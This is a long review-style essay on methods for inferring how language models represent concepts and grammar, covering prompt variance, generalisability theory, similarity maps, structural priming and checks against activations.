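Leaving out random slopes for each model makes a result look more general than it is. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) fitted a mixed-effects regression to 57 combinations of language model and prompt, covering 10 models. Plausibility influenced a model's judgements of validity more when its activations represented plausibility and logical validity more similarly (coefficient 0.56, 95% interval 0.10 to 1.01). The regression gave each model its own intercept but not its own slope, so it assumed the relationship was equally strong in all 10. Allowing the slope to vary, as a claim about language models in general requires, would probably widen the interval, whose lower end is already close to zero.

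### What to treat as random

The terms that belong in the equation depend on the claim. A researcher can claim that one named model codes numbers by size without sampling other models, but a claim about language models in general requires several. These should not all be closely related, because models trained on similar text or derived from one another are not fully independent either.

NIST, the US standards institute, similarly distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of benchmark questions from accuracy on all the questions the set is meant to represent. The two need different estimates of uncertainty. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) uses mixed models to separate the sources of variance and estimate each question's difficulty.

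Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, propose a rule for handling prompt settings, fixed before the analysis. Researchers report each value of a setting separately if they will specify that setting in the published result, as in "accuracy with two worked examples". They average over the setting if they will not specify it and any value could stand in for another. In Li and Ni's data, Llama 3.2 3B beat Qwen2 1.5B by 3.8 percentage points on a set of science questions without worked examples, but lost by 16.6 points with two. The average put Qwen2 ahead by 6.4 points and hid the reversal. Li and Ni found 16 such reversals across four benchmarks, and averaging produced a single winner in 15 of them.

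Yarkoni extends Clark's criticism to psychology as a whole in *The generalizability crisis* (2020). He argues that psychologists routinely treat participants as a random sample but seldom do so for stimuli, tasks or research sites, even when they mean their conclusions to cover all of these. The equivalents in a prompt experiment would include the answer format, the instructions and the surrounding conversation. No experiment can sample everything, and *We need to be braver about the generalizability crisis* (2022) replies that researchers can extend their conclusions step by step and by combining studies. Until that is done, researchers have to word their claims narrowly. An experiment with three templates can support the claim that close numbers are harder for the model to compare when those templates are used, but not a general claim about how the model represents quantity.

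### Generalisability theory

Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed generalisability theory in 1972 to measure how much a score depends on how it was obtained. They called the conditions of measurement, such as items, raters or occasions, facets. The researcher estimates how much variance each facet contributes, alone and in combination with others, and then calculates how reliable the scores would be with more items or raters. The generalisability coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the observed variance that reflects the thing being measured rather than the conditions.

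Several recent studies apply the theory to language models. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined a method for detecting from a model's activations whether it registers that it is being tested. The method compares activations for prompts that announce a test with activations for prompts that resemble ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt and applied the method to four models from one family, using all 36 pairings. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. The coefficient was 0.018 for a single pair of wordings. It would rise only to 0.021 with unlimited test items, but to 0.541 with unlimited wordings, because the models' ranking changed with the wording.

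In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) used five methods to elicit models' preferences about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down. Among the five models with enough usable answers, 87.6% of the variance distinguishing one model's preferences from another's depended on the method. In simulated data with no effect of method, that figure exceeded 36.5% only one time in 20. Reaching a coefficient of 0.80 would take about 38 methods. Hung's methods differ much more than paraphrases do, since one elicits a choice and another an exchange rate, so the result is mainly evidence against relying on a single readout.

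Prompts matter much less in other settings. Messing analysed three models on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and found that the prompt terms explained only 2.7% of the variance in the estimated average. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the responses were cut off before they reached an answer. Messing excluded this wording because it changed the answer format. If he had kept it and marked those responses wrong, the prompt terms would have explained 70% of the variance.

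Variance estimates therefore apply only to a particular task, set of prompts and scoring rule, so a real experiment needs its own estimate rather than the correlation of 0.3 from the worked example. Messing recommends a small pilot study to find the largest sources of variance before spending the rest of the budget. The estimates can be very imprecise with few models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared five models and obtained a coefficient of 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879, which is compatible with anything from useless to good measurement.

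All these coefficients concern differences between models, but a researcher studying representational structure more often needs to compare items within one model, for instance to find which pairs of numbers it confuses. Li and Ni estimated how well a single prompt configuration measures the difficulty of each item for a model, and found a reliability of at most 0.65 in every model they tested. By the standard formula, averaging over five configurations would raise a reliability of 0.65 to 0.90. This takes modest extra effort and makes conclusions about individual items much safer.

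### The freedom to choose prompts

Noël's 36 pairs of wordings also show how much the choice of prompt can affect a result. With the same models, test items and calculation, the correlation between a model's score and its size was +0.94 for one pair and −0.82 for another. The correlation was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Two published studies had disagreed about the direction of this relationship, and both results lie within Noël's range. Each study had used only one wording, so they could have disagreed without either team doing anything improper.

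Deliberately selecting wordings for their results is worse. If a claimed effect doesn't exist and a researcher tries ten independent wordings, the chance that at least one gives a significant result at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Messing cites a study of texts labelled by language models in which searching for a suitable model and prompt could reverse the direction of 68% of the significant effects. Experimenters who study people have the same freedom when they choose stimuli, as *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets* describes for research on spoken words. But they have to recruit participants for every attempt, while a researcher studying a language model can try a new prompt in seconds.

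Preregistration limits this freedom. The researcher publicly posts dated hypotheses, materials and an analysis plan before collecting data. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) preregistered all its experiments on ChatGPT and the open model Vicuna. Hung recorded four predictions and four rules of analysis in the project's files before the main run, and committed to reporting a result for the first prediction as null if it fell within the range expected by chance. Hung acknowledges that this record is weaker than a public registration with a third party.

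Preregistration is also less convincing for models than for people, because someone with access to a model can secretly run a whole study in an afternoon before registering it, which a psychologist cannot easily do. Readers can have more confidence if the plan specifies a procedure for producing the prompts instead of a finished list, and if the researcher runs that procedure only after registering. Testing the prediction on a model released after registration would be better still, provided the claim is meant to cover such models.

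### Hosted models and replication

Companies can change a hosted model without changing its name. If this happens between two conditions of an experiment, the update will look like an effect of the prompt. Running the conditions in random order spreads any change evenly across them. Repeating a few fixed control prompts throughout the experiment can reveal a change, if the researcher knows how much the answers normally vary. Dated version names such as "gpt-4-0613" help, but only while the company offers that version. With open models, the researcher can keep a copy of the parameters. Noël recorded the exact revision of every model used.

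Published studies often omit details needed to repeat them. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 published experiments in which models made economic decisions, and only four stated how many answers were invalid. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) found 27 papers in leading journals that used language models to measure social concepts. Only four explained how they turned the model's text into a number or category. One paper reran the model until it produced a number, which could bias the results if the model tends not to give numbers on certain topics.

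Small technical choices also affect results. Noël identified 12 ways to carry out the same published method that all fit its description. They differed in details such as how the prompt file marked line breaks and whether the calculation included tokens containing only spaces. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other source in the analysis.

To repeat a prompt experiment, another researcher needs at least the following:

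- the exact model version, the provider, the dates of the runs, and any compression of the parameters
- every prompt in full, including system instructions and earlier messages, as well as the prompts that the researcher tried and dropped
- the temperature and other settings, even when they were defaults, since the defaults of the four models that Wang and colleagues tested ranged from 0.3 to 1
- the numbers of items, paraphrases and answers per prompt, and which of these the analysis treated as random samples
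- the rule for scoring answers, and the number of refusals and invalid answers in each condition
- the raw responses

Software can record much of this automatically. *R.U.Psycho?* (Schelb, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that keeps an experiment's models, prompt templates, questionnaires and settings in one file, which another researcher can run again. The raw responses are especially valuable for hosted models, because nobody can collect new answers from a version once the company withdraws it. Other researchers can still rescore the saved responses and calculate the variance between prompts.

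## Inferring structure from similarity judgements and priming

A reliable difference between two answers shows that a model distinguishes two items. Many claims about representational structure are broader, such as that a model sorts thirty objects into tools and reptiles, or that it treats two sentences as having the same grammatical form. To study such claims in people, psychologists mainly either collect many similarity judgements and turn them into a map, or test whether one item changes how people handle the next, an effect called priming. Researchers have tried both methods on language models.

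### From judgements to a map

In the 1960s the psychologist Roger Shepard helped to develop multidimensional scaling, which places items on a map so that similar items lie close together. It starts from a table with a distance for every pair of items. Several tasks can supply the distances:

- In a rating task, the subject rates each pair from 1 (extremely dissimilar) to 7 (extremely similar). Subtracting the rating from 8 gives a distance.
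- In a feature-listing task, the subject lists each item's features, then says which items have each feature on the combined list. Every item becomes a row of ones and zeros. If two items have four features each and share three, the cosine of the angle between their rows is 3/4, so their distance is 0.25.
- In a triplet task, the subject sees a target and chooses which of two other items is more like it. A program moves the items around until their positions predict the choices as well as possible, so this task gives a map directly, and the distances come from the map.

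Triplets avoid a problem with ratings, where people use numerical scales differently. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) gives this as the reason for choosing triplets, and draws on the judgements of 1,322 people. Ratings from a single model don't vary between raters in this way, but the model may still favour certain numbers.

Suppose two tasks give these distances for four items:

| Pair | Task 1 | Task 2 |
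|---|---|---|
| hammer and saw | 2 | 2 |
| cobra and gecko | 2 | 2 |
| saw and cobra | 6 | 6.32 |
| hammer and gecko | 6 | 6.32 |
| hammer and cobra | 6.32 | 6 |
| saw and gecko | 6.32 | 6 |

The classical form of multidimensional scaling squares each distance d and calculates

b(i,j) = −½ [d²(i,j) − mean of row i − mean of column j + overall mean],

where the means are those of the full table of squared distances, including the zeros between each item and itself. For task 1 every mean is 20, so b(hammer, saw) is −½(4 − 20 − 20 + 20) = 8. If a flat map fits the distances exactly, b(i,j) equals x(i)x(j) + y(i)y(j), where x and y are the items' coordinates measured from the centre. The method works backwards from these products to the coordinates, starting with the direction in which the items differ most. Task 1 gives a rectangle:

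- hammer (−3, −1) and saw (−3, 1)
- gecko (3, −1) and cobra (3, 1)

The long side separates tools from reptiles. The short side separates the saw and the cobra from the other two, perhaps because they are more dangerous. In the map from task 2, the cobra and the gecko have swapped places.

Triplet choices reveal the long side much more easily than the short one. One common rule, leaving out a small constant, is that for a target a the subject chooses b over c with probability

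d(a,c)² / [d(a,b)² + d(a,c)²].

With the hammer as target, the map from task 1 predicts that the subject will choose the saw over the gecko 90% of the time, but the gecko over the cobra only 53% of the time. Recovering the short side would therefore take many more judgements.

Language models can produce recognisable maps in this way. People rate two musical notes as less similar the further apart they are in pitch, except that notes an octave apart seem more alike, so their ratings give a helix. Ku and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-3's ratings also gave a helix, and GPT-4's ratings of colours gave something like a colour wheel. These models had learned about sound and colour mostly from text, which often includes the fact that notes an octave apart share a name. The maps show that the models can use this knowledge to answer questions about similarity, but it is less clear that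 they arrange notes in a helix when they are not asked to compare them.

The psychologist Amos Tversky long ago objected to drawing such maps at all. On a map, the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A, but people's similarity judgements break this rule and others that distances must obey. Someone may judge a caiman to be very like a crocodile, but a crocodile to be less like a caiman. Researchers can check a model for this asymmetry by asking about every pair in both orders before they average the answers.

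### Measuring how well two maps agree

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems by correlating their tables of pairwise similarities or distances over the same items. The tables can come from answers or activations, and from people or models, because RSA compares only the relations among the items. Researchers often use Spearman's correlation, which compares the rank order of the pairs. In the example, the ranks under task 1 are 1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 3.5, 5.5 and 5.5, with tied pairs sharing a rank. Under task 2 they are 1.5, 1.5, 5.5, 5.5, 3.5 and 3.5. The correlation between the two sets of ranks is 0.50.

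Procrustes analysis compares the maps instead. It centres them, scales them to the same size, and rotates or reflects one to fit the other as closely as possible. With the coordinates of the centred maps in matrices X and Y, the Procrustes correlation is

r = (sum of the singular values of XᵀY) / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖).

The singular values measure how much the two maps overlap along each axis after the best rotation, and ‖X‖² is the sum of the squared coordinates in X. In the example, that sum is 4 × (9 + 1) = 40 for both maps. The long sides match perfectly and contribute 4 × 9 = 36, while the short sides contribute 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0. The correlation is 36/40 = 0.9. Its square, 0.81, indicates how much of the variation in one map the other accounts for, as an ordinary r² does.

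The maps differ completely in their second dimension, yet the squared Procrustes correlation is 0.81, and an ordinary correlation of the distances would be 0.99. Both measures give most weight to large distances, and the largest here are between tools and reptiles. Two maps of items that fall into two obvious groups can therefore correlate highly while having little in common besides that grouping. Spearman's correlation gives small differences more weight, perhaps too much if they are only noise.

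### One set of concepts, three tasks

*Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) compared maps from all three tasks, in people and in language models. The 30 concepts were 15 tools, such as "anvil" and "paint brush", and 15 reptiles or amphibians, such as "caiman" and "toad".

The human data came from different groups. About 1,000 Dutch speakers in Belgium had listed features of objects for an earlier study, and four raters had then judged which objects had which features. In the United States, 18 online workers answered 200 triplet questions each, and ten others rated all 435 pairs. GPT-3 did the same tasks. It listed features five times for each concept, which gave 580 different features, and then answered yes or no to whether each concept had each feature. It also answered the same triplet questions and rated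 every pair. The researchers reduced each set of answers to a three-dimensional map.

| Maps compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature lists and triplets | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Feature lists and ratings | 0.84 | below 0.50 |
| Triplets and ratings | 0.72 | below 0.50 |

The figures are squared Procrustes correlations. The human maps agreed well even though the tasks, languages and participants differed. Suresh and colleagues concluded that people's behaviour in many tasks draws on a common conceptual core, and that a language model may have no such core. The reason they offered is that a word's activations depend on the surrounding text, so a change of task could change how the model organises the concepts.

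GPT-3's feature and triplet maps, however, agreed with each other as well as the least similar pair of human maps did, at 0.72. Its feature map also accounted for 78–89% of the variation in the human maps, and its triplet map for 69–82%. Its rating map accounted for only 51% of the variation in the human rating map, 32% in the human feature map and 14% in the human triplet map. Most of the incoherence therefore comes from the rating task, and may be due to how GPT-3 gave ratings.

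One possibility is noise. Random errors in two measures reduce the agreement between them, roughly according to

observed r² = true r² × reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2.

Suresh and colleagues report no repeated ratings from GPT-3, so the reliability of its ratings is unknown. The human ratings, averaged over ten people, had a reliability of 0.98. If the reliability of GPT-3's ratings were 0.5, they could explain at most half of the variation in any other map, even if both reflected the same concepts.

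Pooling the raters probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If 0.98 is the reliability of the ten-person average, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.83 for one person. Using one person's ratings would then lower the human figures from 0.84 to about 0.71 and from 0.72 to about 0.61, so GPT-3's ratings would have to be much noisier than one person's for its figures to fall below 0.50. Noise should also weaken every comparison in about the same proportion, but GPT-3's ratings agreed with the human feature map 38% as well as the human ratings did, and with the human triplet map only 19% as well. This suggests a systematic difference in its ratings, although the estimates are rough with only 30 concepts. The difference could come from how GPT-3 used the rating scale rather than from its concepts.

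The high figures are also open to question, because the tools and reptiles form two obvious groups. In about 52% of random triplets, one option belongs to the target's group and the other doesn't. If subjects always chose the option from the target's group, a map that only separated tools from reptiles would get all of these right. It would get half of the rest right by chance, for a total of 76%. The actual maps predicted 75% of the human choices held back for testing and 78% of GPT-3's, so they may contain little beyond the division into two groups. Many of the other questions, such as whether a caiman or a tortoise is more like an anvil, had no sensible answer.

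Suresh and colleagues observe that the human triplet and rating maps show little structure within each group. They also note that GPT-3's triplet map looks very different from the human one within groups, although the two agree at 0.80 overall. Analysing tools and reptiles separately would show whether people still have the more coherent structure when the easy distinction between the two groups is removed.

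Two other models, FLAN-T5 XXL and FLAN-UL2, did the triplet and rating tasks. FLAN-T5 XXL's ratings didn't reliably separate even tools from reptiles. When models reasoned in writing before answering, some of their maps became more similar to the human ones, but agreement between tasks rose in only some models and never reached the human level.

All these models are now old. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) still cites the result as evidence that language models' conceptual structure varies with the task, but it is not known whether the leading models of 2026 would show the same gap. Repeating the GPT-3 experiment would take about 22,000 short prompts, most of them yes-or-no questions about features, and should include repeated ratings and more than two groups of concepts. Until then, the GPT-3 study is good evidence that the model's ratings cannot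 substitute for its other judgements, but weaker evidence about whether language models have a conceptual core.

### Stability across contexts

A model's activations can change with the context while the relations among them stay the same, just as rotating a map moves the houses on it but leaves the distances between them unchanged. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, tested for this in Llama 3 70B, an open model. They gave the model descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and asked it for the word described. Each prompt began with 1 to 120 worked examples about other concepts. The researchers recorded activations near the end of the network, just before the model answered, and used RSA to compare the relations among the activations for 1,854 everyday objects across contexts.

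With one worked example, the structure correlated at 0.80 with the structure formed after 120 examples, and with 24 it correlated at 0.97. The model's accuracy rose at the same time, from 79.5% to 89.5%. Across 67 open models, those with a structure closer to Llama's also tended to do better on other tests of language and reasoning. Xu and colleagues describe the structure as independent of context.

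This doesn't contradict the GPT-3 result. The context varied but the task didn't, so the study doesn't show whether the same relations would appear if the model rated pairs or listed features. The researchers also took the activations just before the answer, when the activations have to favour the next word. If the model is about to write "moon" in both contexts, the two states will be alike partly for that reason, so the structures should become more alike as the model finds the right word more often. This may be why alignment and accuracy rose together, with a correlation of 0.98. Measuring the activations earlier in the network, or in a task with a different answer, would help to separate the structure of the concepts from that of the vocabulary.

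The structure also only partly matched people's judgements. When people saw pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out, the model's activations predicted 52% of their choices. Guessing would give 33%, and disagreement among people limited the achievable accuracy to about 68%. The errors were concentrated where people had relied on colour or texture. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model need not use this structure when it writes ordinary text.

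### Letting the answers choose the next question

Comparing every pair works for a few dozen items, but some domains have too many items for that. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, studied which colours GPT-4 associates with six things, including strawberries and lavender. They specified each colour by its hue, saturation and lightness, which gives millions of combinations. Most of these look nothing like a strawberry, so asking about colours at random would waste most of the questions.

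Markov chain Monte Carlo concentrates the questions on plausible colours. The version for language models works like this:

1. Start with any colour.
2. Generate a new colour, usually a small random step away and occasionally from anywhere in the colour space.
3. Ask the model which of the two better matches a strawberry, with the options in random order.
4. Keep the colour it chooses, and repeat from step 2.

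Let p(x) be how strongly the model associates colour x with strawberries, as a probability. The method assumes that the model chooses a new colour x′ over the current colour x with probability

p(x′) / [p(x′) + p(x)].

If it does, the chain eventually visits each colour in proportion to p. Suppose there are only two colours, and red has three times the probability of pink. The model should choose red 75% of the time, whichever colour is current, so the chain will spend 75% of its time at red. The collected colours then show the whole range that the model accepts and how common each colour is.

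Zhu and colleagues stress that the method depends on the model choosing in these proportions, but a model may not do so. If it picked red 95% of the time, the chain would spend 95% of its time there, and the colours would look less varied than the model's associations are. If it always picked option A, the random order of the options would make the chain wander over the entire colour space, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the model associates strawberries with every colour. An experimenter could check how the model chooses by asking about the same pair of colours many times.

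They compared the method with three others: asking GPT-4 for a colour outright, asking whether random colours matched, and hiding one of a colour's three numbers for GPT-4 to fill in. Each method ran for 500 steps, and all except the direct question ran four times. Markov chain Monte Carlo came closest to the human colour distributions for four of the six things, but the distances were still 0.81 to 0.98 out of a maximum of 1. Part of that distance may be an artefact of dividing the colour space into 1,800 cells and comparing runs of 500 answers. Even two runs from the same broad distribution might share few cells. Comparing one group of people with another would have shown what distance to expect.

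Similarity to people is also the wrong test of how GPT-4 itself represents colour. A better test would be to check whether the recovered distribution predicts GPT-4's answers to new questions about colours in a different format.

### Structural priming

Similarity judgements require subjects to compare things explicitly, whereas priming experiments don't. In 1986 Kathryn Bock showed that people tend to repeat the grammatical form of a sentence they have just encountered. After an active sentence, they are more likely to describe a new event with another active sentence, such as "one of the fans punched the referee", than with a passive one. Psychologists call the earlier sentence the prime and the later one the target.

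The two sentences can describe different events in different words. If the first still affects the form of the second, people must retain something from it that is general enough to apply to both. In 2017, Holly Branigan and Martin Pickering based a general approach to linguistic representation on this inference. They argue that the structures that can be primed are the abstract representations people acquire when they learn a language.

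Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, adapted the method to models. One set of their sentences used the two ways in which English can describe giving:

- Prepositional prime: "A pilot bought a pie for an attorney"
- Double-object prime: "A pilot bought an attorney a pie"
- Prepositional target: "The professor sent the tea to the band"

For a target with structure X, they calculated

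priming effect = log P(target | prime with X) − log P(target | prime with Y),

where the two primes have the same content but different structures. Because the target is the same in both terms, its length and the rarity of its words cancel out. An effect of 0.69 means that the matching prime doubles the target's probability.

The prime and target shared no nouns or verbs, and their words were not associated in a database of human word associations. If one sentence had "the", the other had "a" or "an", and if one had "to", the other had "for". Passive sentences all need "by", so the researchers could remove only part of the overlap between them. They paired each target with ten primes, giving 15,000 pairs for each structure.

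GPT-2 Large gave the target a higher probability after the matching prime in 65% of prepositional cases, 72% of double-object cases, 61% of active cases and 81% of passive cases. The effect has to appear for both structures in a pair. A small dialogue model, for example, gave active sentences a higher probability after passive primes than after active ones, so it wasn't responding to a match. Of the GPT-2, DialoGPT and GPT-Neo models tested, only the two largest versions of GPT-2 showed an effect for all four structures.

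Further experiments on GPT-2 Large changed one property of the sentences at a time:

| Change | Effect on priming in GPT-2 Large | In people |
|---|---|---|
| Prime and target share function words, such as "the" and "to" | Much stronger | Priming does not depend on shared function words |
| The prime is nonsense, such as "the iron threw the hero to the chocolate" | Weaker for passive and double-object sentences, and gone or reversed for the others | About as strong as after normal sentences |
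| One sentence has a longer phrase, such as "the awful tea from Spain" | Still present, but sometimes weaker | About the same |

The longer phrases change the sequence of parts of speech but not the overall structure of the sentence. Because priming persisted, Sinclair and colleagues infer that the model represents some hierarchical structure as well as word order. The other two rows suggest that the model represents structure less separately from words and meaning than people do.

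Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, tested later models, including Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, on the sentences about giving. Only 26–38% of the sentences showed priming in both directions, and the average effects were more lopsided than in GPT-2.

Part of the imbalance comes from how priming is measured. "The girl gave the ball to the boy" and "The girl gave the boy the ball" begin with the same four words. If a prepositional prime makes "The girl gave the" more likely, the measured priming effect rises for the prepositional target and falls equally for the other, although these words fit both structures. When Jumelet and colleagues counted only the words after the two sentences diverge, the correlation between the two effects in the chat version of Llama 2 weakened from −0.76 to −0.52.

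These experiments measure the probabilities of sentences written in advance. *Patterns of Priming in Production* (Pucci, Li and Sinclair, 2026) instead had models such as Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B complete openings like "The student sent the". The models used each structure more often after a prime that had it, especially when the new sentence mentioned a person from the prime. Without a prime, they rarely produced either structure. The primed completions also repeated more of the prime's words and meaning, so it is unclear how much of the effect is purely grammatical. The classifier that labelled the completions agreed with human annotators 86–90% of the time overall but was much less accurate on prepositional sentences, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

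### Priming across languages

A prime and target in different languages share almost no words. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2023), in *Structural Priming Demonstrates Abstract Grammatical Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, gave seven multilingual models the sentences from human experiments on bilinguals. They calculated the probability of each structure given that the model produces one of two target sentences. For example, if the prepositional target has a probability of 0.04 after a prepositional prime and the double-object target 0.01, the prepositional share is 0.04/0.05 = 80%. If the probabilities after a double-object prime are 0.03 and 0.02, the share is 60%, and the priming effect is 20 percentage points.

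All seven models showed priming within Dutch, Greek and Mandarin. Between languages, most models showed significant priming in 8 of 12 tests. Priming between Dutch and English was strong in both directions, while priming between German and English was mostly too weak to detect. Polish and Greek primes affected English targets in several models, but English primes had little effect on Polish or Greek targets. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the models were trained on too little Polish and Greek, or that they handle word endings poorly, since both languages rely on endings more than English does.

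Two of the models, which had not been trained on Greek, showed priming from one Greek sentence to another but not between Greek and English. The Greek passive sentences all contained the same word for "by", and a model can learn to assign a higher probability to words that have just appeared, even in a language it wasn't trained on. Priming within a single language can therefore result from repeated words rather than grammar, which is much less likely when the sentences are in different languages.

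Even so, priming between languages does not prove that a model uses one representation for both. Sentences with similar structures tend to occur together, so a model could learn that a passive in one language predicts a passive in the other while representing the two separately. To learn this, it would need some text that switches between languages. Michaelov and colleagues consider this explanation much less plausible for priming between languages than within one, but they don't rule it out.

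### What priming adds to similarity ratings

A model can rate a crocodile and a caiman as similar because its training text says they are. The rating shows that the model can report the relation, but not that the relation affects anything else it does. The prompts in a priming experiment don't mention grammatical form. If the controls work, the experiment shows that a shared form changes the model's predictions about ordinary text, so the model must be using some information about that form. Finding the internal state that carries this information still requires studying the activations.

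Priming can also reveal one-way effects. In some models, a passive prime makes both active and passive sentences more likely to follow. Averaging the passive-to-active and active-to-passive effects into a single distance on a map would hide this.

Researchers can also use priming to build a similarity table. Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen (2019), in *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations in Neural Language Models*, did this with seven sentence structures and 75 small LSTM networks. Five of the structures contained a relative clause, as in "The conspiracy that the employee welcomed divided the beautiful country". The other two joined verbs with "and", as in "The conspiracy welcomed the employee and divided the beautiful country". They briefly trained each network on 20 sentences with one structure, then measured how far its surprisal fell on 50 new sentences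 with the same or another structure. They corrected for each structure's initial surprisal, because surprisal can fall further when it starts high.

Each structure primed itself most strongly. Different kinds of relative clause also primed one another more than they primed the sentences with "and", even though the test sentences used nearly the same words. Among the relative clauses, priming was stronger between two that were both passive or both omitted words such as "that". The networks therefore seemed to group the sentences much as a linguist would.

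The extra training changed the networks' parameters, so this is not prompt perturbation, but a researcher could fill the same table by placing the sentences in the prompt, as Sinclair and colleagues did. Prasad and colleagues also expected networks in which priming revealed more abstract groupings to make fewer errors in subject-verb agreement, but they found no evidence of this.

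## Checking the inference against the model's activations

With an open model, a researcher can test a structure inferred from prompts against the model's activations. For example, a model's answers may suggest that it represents 49 and 51 as closer together than 41 and 59. The researcher can start with representational similarity analysis (RSA), correlating the similarities among the answers with the similarities among the activations for the same numbers. The researcher can then train a probe to predict a number's size from the activations.

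Neither check shows that the model uses the information, so the last one is to intervene by changing the activations and letting the model finish its computation. In the kind of intervention called steering, the researcher adds a chosen direction v to the activations h:

h′ = h + s·v,

where s sets the strength of the push. If the model compares numbers by a code for size, pushing the activations for 49 towards those for larger numbers should make it more likely to answer that 49 is larger than 51.

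A null result is usually harder to interpret than a positive one:

| Check | What a positive result supports | What a null result may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Compare similarities | The answers and the activations share some relations among the items | The answers are noisy, the researcher chose the wrong layer, or the answers depend on something else |
| Train a probe | The activations contain the information in a form the probe can read | The information is absent, or its form is too complex for the probe |
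| Intervene | The model uses this state, or another state that the change disturbed | The model does not use this state for the task, the push was too weak, or it was in the wrong place |

### Similarity in answers and in activations

Psychologists who collect word associations assume that these reveal how people organise meaning, but they cannot observe that organisation directly. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption on eight open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used 5,000 common English nouns and ran over 17.5 million trials of two tasks.

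- In forced choice, the model saw a noun with 16 others and picked the two most closely related to it. Over 313 trials, each noun appeared with every other noun once.
- In free association, the model saw a noun and wrote five words that it brought to mind. Each model did this 126 times per noun.

Both tasks gave about 600 usable responses per noun. The researchers weighted each response by how much more often it followed a given noun than chance would predict:

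weight = max(0, log [P(noun, response) / (P(noun) × P(response))]).

If "leash" follows "dog" four times as often as expected, its weight is log 4, or about 1.39. Two nouns count as similar if they have similar weighted responses.

For the internal side, the researchers recorded each noun's activations at every layer in four contexts. These were ordinary sentences (averaged over 50 of them), a question about the noun's meaning, and the instructions for each of the two tasks. They then correlated the similarities over 500,000 pairs of nouns. For comparison, they did the same with similarities from two older language systems and from the average of the other seven models:

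| Source of the similarities | Mean correlation with a model's activations |
|---|---|
| Activations of the other seven models | 0.74 |
| The model's forced choices | 0.43 |
| FastText, an older set of word vectors | 0.20 |
| The model's free associations | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

The low figure for free association may reflect sparse responses rather than a different structure behind the models' associations. A model produced only about 22 different words per noun on average, so even two related nouns might share few responses. Forced choice avoids this problem because it compares every noun with every other. It did better mostly on the more distant relations, and the two tasks were almost equally good at finding a noun's closest neighbours. Of the five nouns nearest to a given noun in the activations, forced choice recovered 20% and free association 18%, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

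The results also depended on the input text, the layer and the model. With activations averaged over ordinary sentences, the correlation for forced choice was 0.35, and it peaked about 72% of the way through the network. With the task instructions, it was 0.46 and peaked at about 30%. The correlation was 0.08 for Qwen2.5 7B with ordinary sentences and 0.55 for Gemma 2 9B with the forced-choice instructions. A researcher who had tested only Qwen2.5 7B with ordinary sentences might have concluded that its choices are almost unrelated to its activations.

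### Shared structure and one model's own structure

Much of the 0.43 correlation between a model's forced-choice answers and its activations could come from structure that all the models share, since any competent model will treat "cat" and "dog" as similar. The consensus, an average of the other models, contains no information from the model under study, yet it predicted that model's activations much better than the model's own answers did. Schiekiera and colleagues note that the forced-choice correlation is roughly 58% of the consensus correlation. Forced choice explains 18% of the variance, compared with 55% for the consensus, so by that measure it reaches only a third of the consensus figure.

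Schiekiera and colleagues tested what a model's answers add by predicting similarities among nouns that they had kept out of the fitting. FastText, BERT and the consensus together explained 56.9% of the variance on average. Adding forced choice raised this by 2.2 percentage points, about a twentieth of the remaining variance, and adding free association raised it by 0.2 points. The gain from forced choice also depended on subtracting the average activation before measuring similarity. Without this step, the gain fell to 0.4 points but remained positive for every model.

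Averaging the activations of some open models would probably give a better estimate of how a closed model organises common nouns than running 1.5 million forced-choice prompts. The average cannot show how the closed model differs from the others, and forced choice has so far recovered little of that difference. The comparison is somewhat unfair to forced choice because the average and the activations it is compared with were recorded for the same noun in the same prompt. Some of their agreement may come from this shared method, as with hunger and thirst measured in the same activity wheel.

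Forced choices carry a lot of information about which model made them. Given one noun's forced-choice similarities to 1,000 others, a classifier identified the right model out of eight 99.96% of the time, compared with 58.7% for free association and 12.5% for guessing. But identifying a model from its answers is much easier than recovering its structure, because a model can be recognisable by how it tends to choose. For example, a model that chooses more consistently will tend to have higher similarities throughout, however it organises meaning.

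### Paper losses and realised losses

A gambler who is 100 francs down but still playing has a paper loss, which becomes realised when they cash out. In 2016 the economist Alex Imas reported that people take more risk after a paper loss and less after a realised one. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) used this effect to compare what prompts, probes and steering reveal about the distinction.

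In one study, researchers described gains and losses of various sizes to 25 models and asked for a next wager, from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs, and a risk preference from 1 to 5. The descriptions changed the models' answers, but not in the way they change people's. For instance, larger realised losses led to higher wagers than small ones. Based on the answers alone, the models might have been responding to the size of the loss or to the wording, without distinguishing realised losses from unrealised ones.

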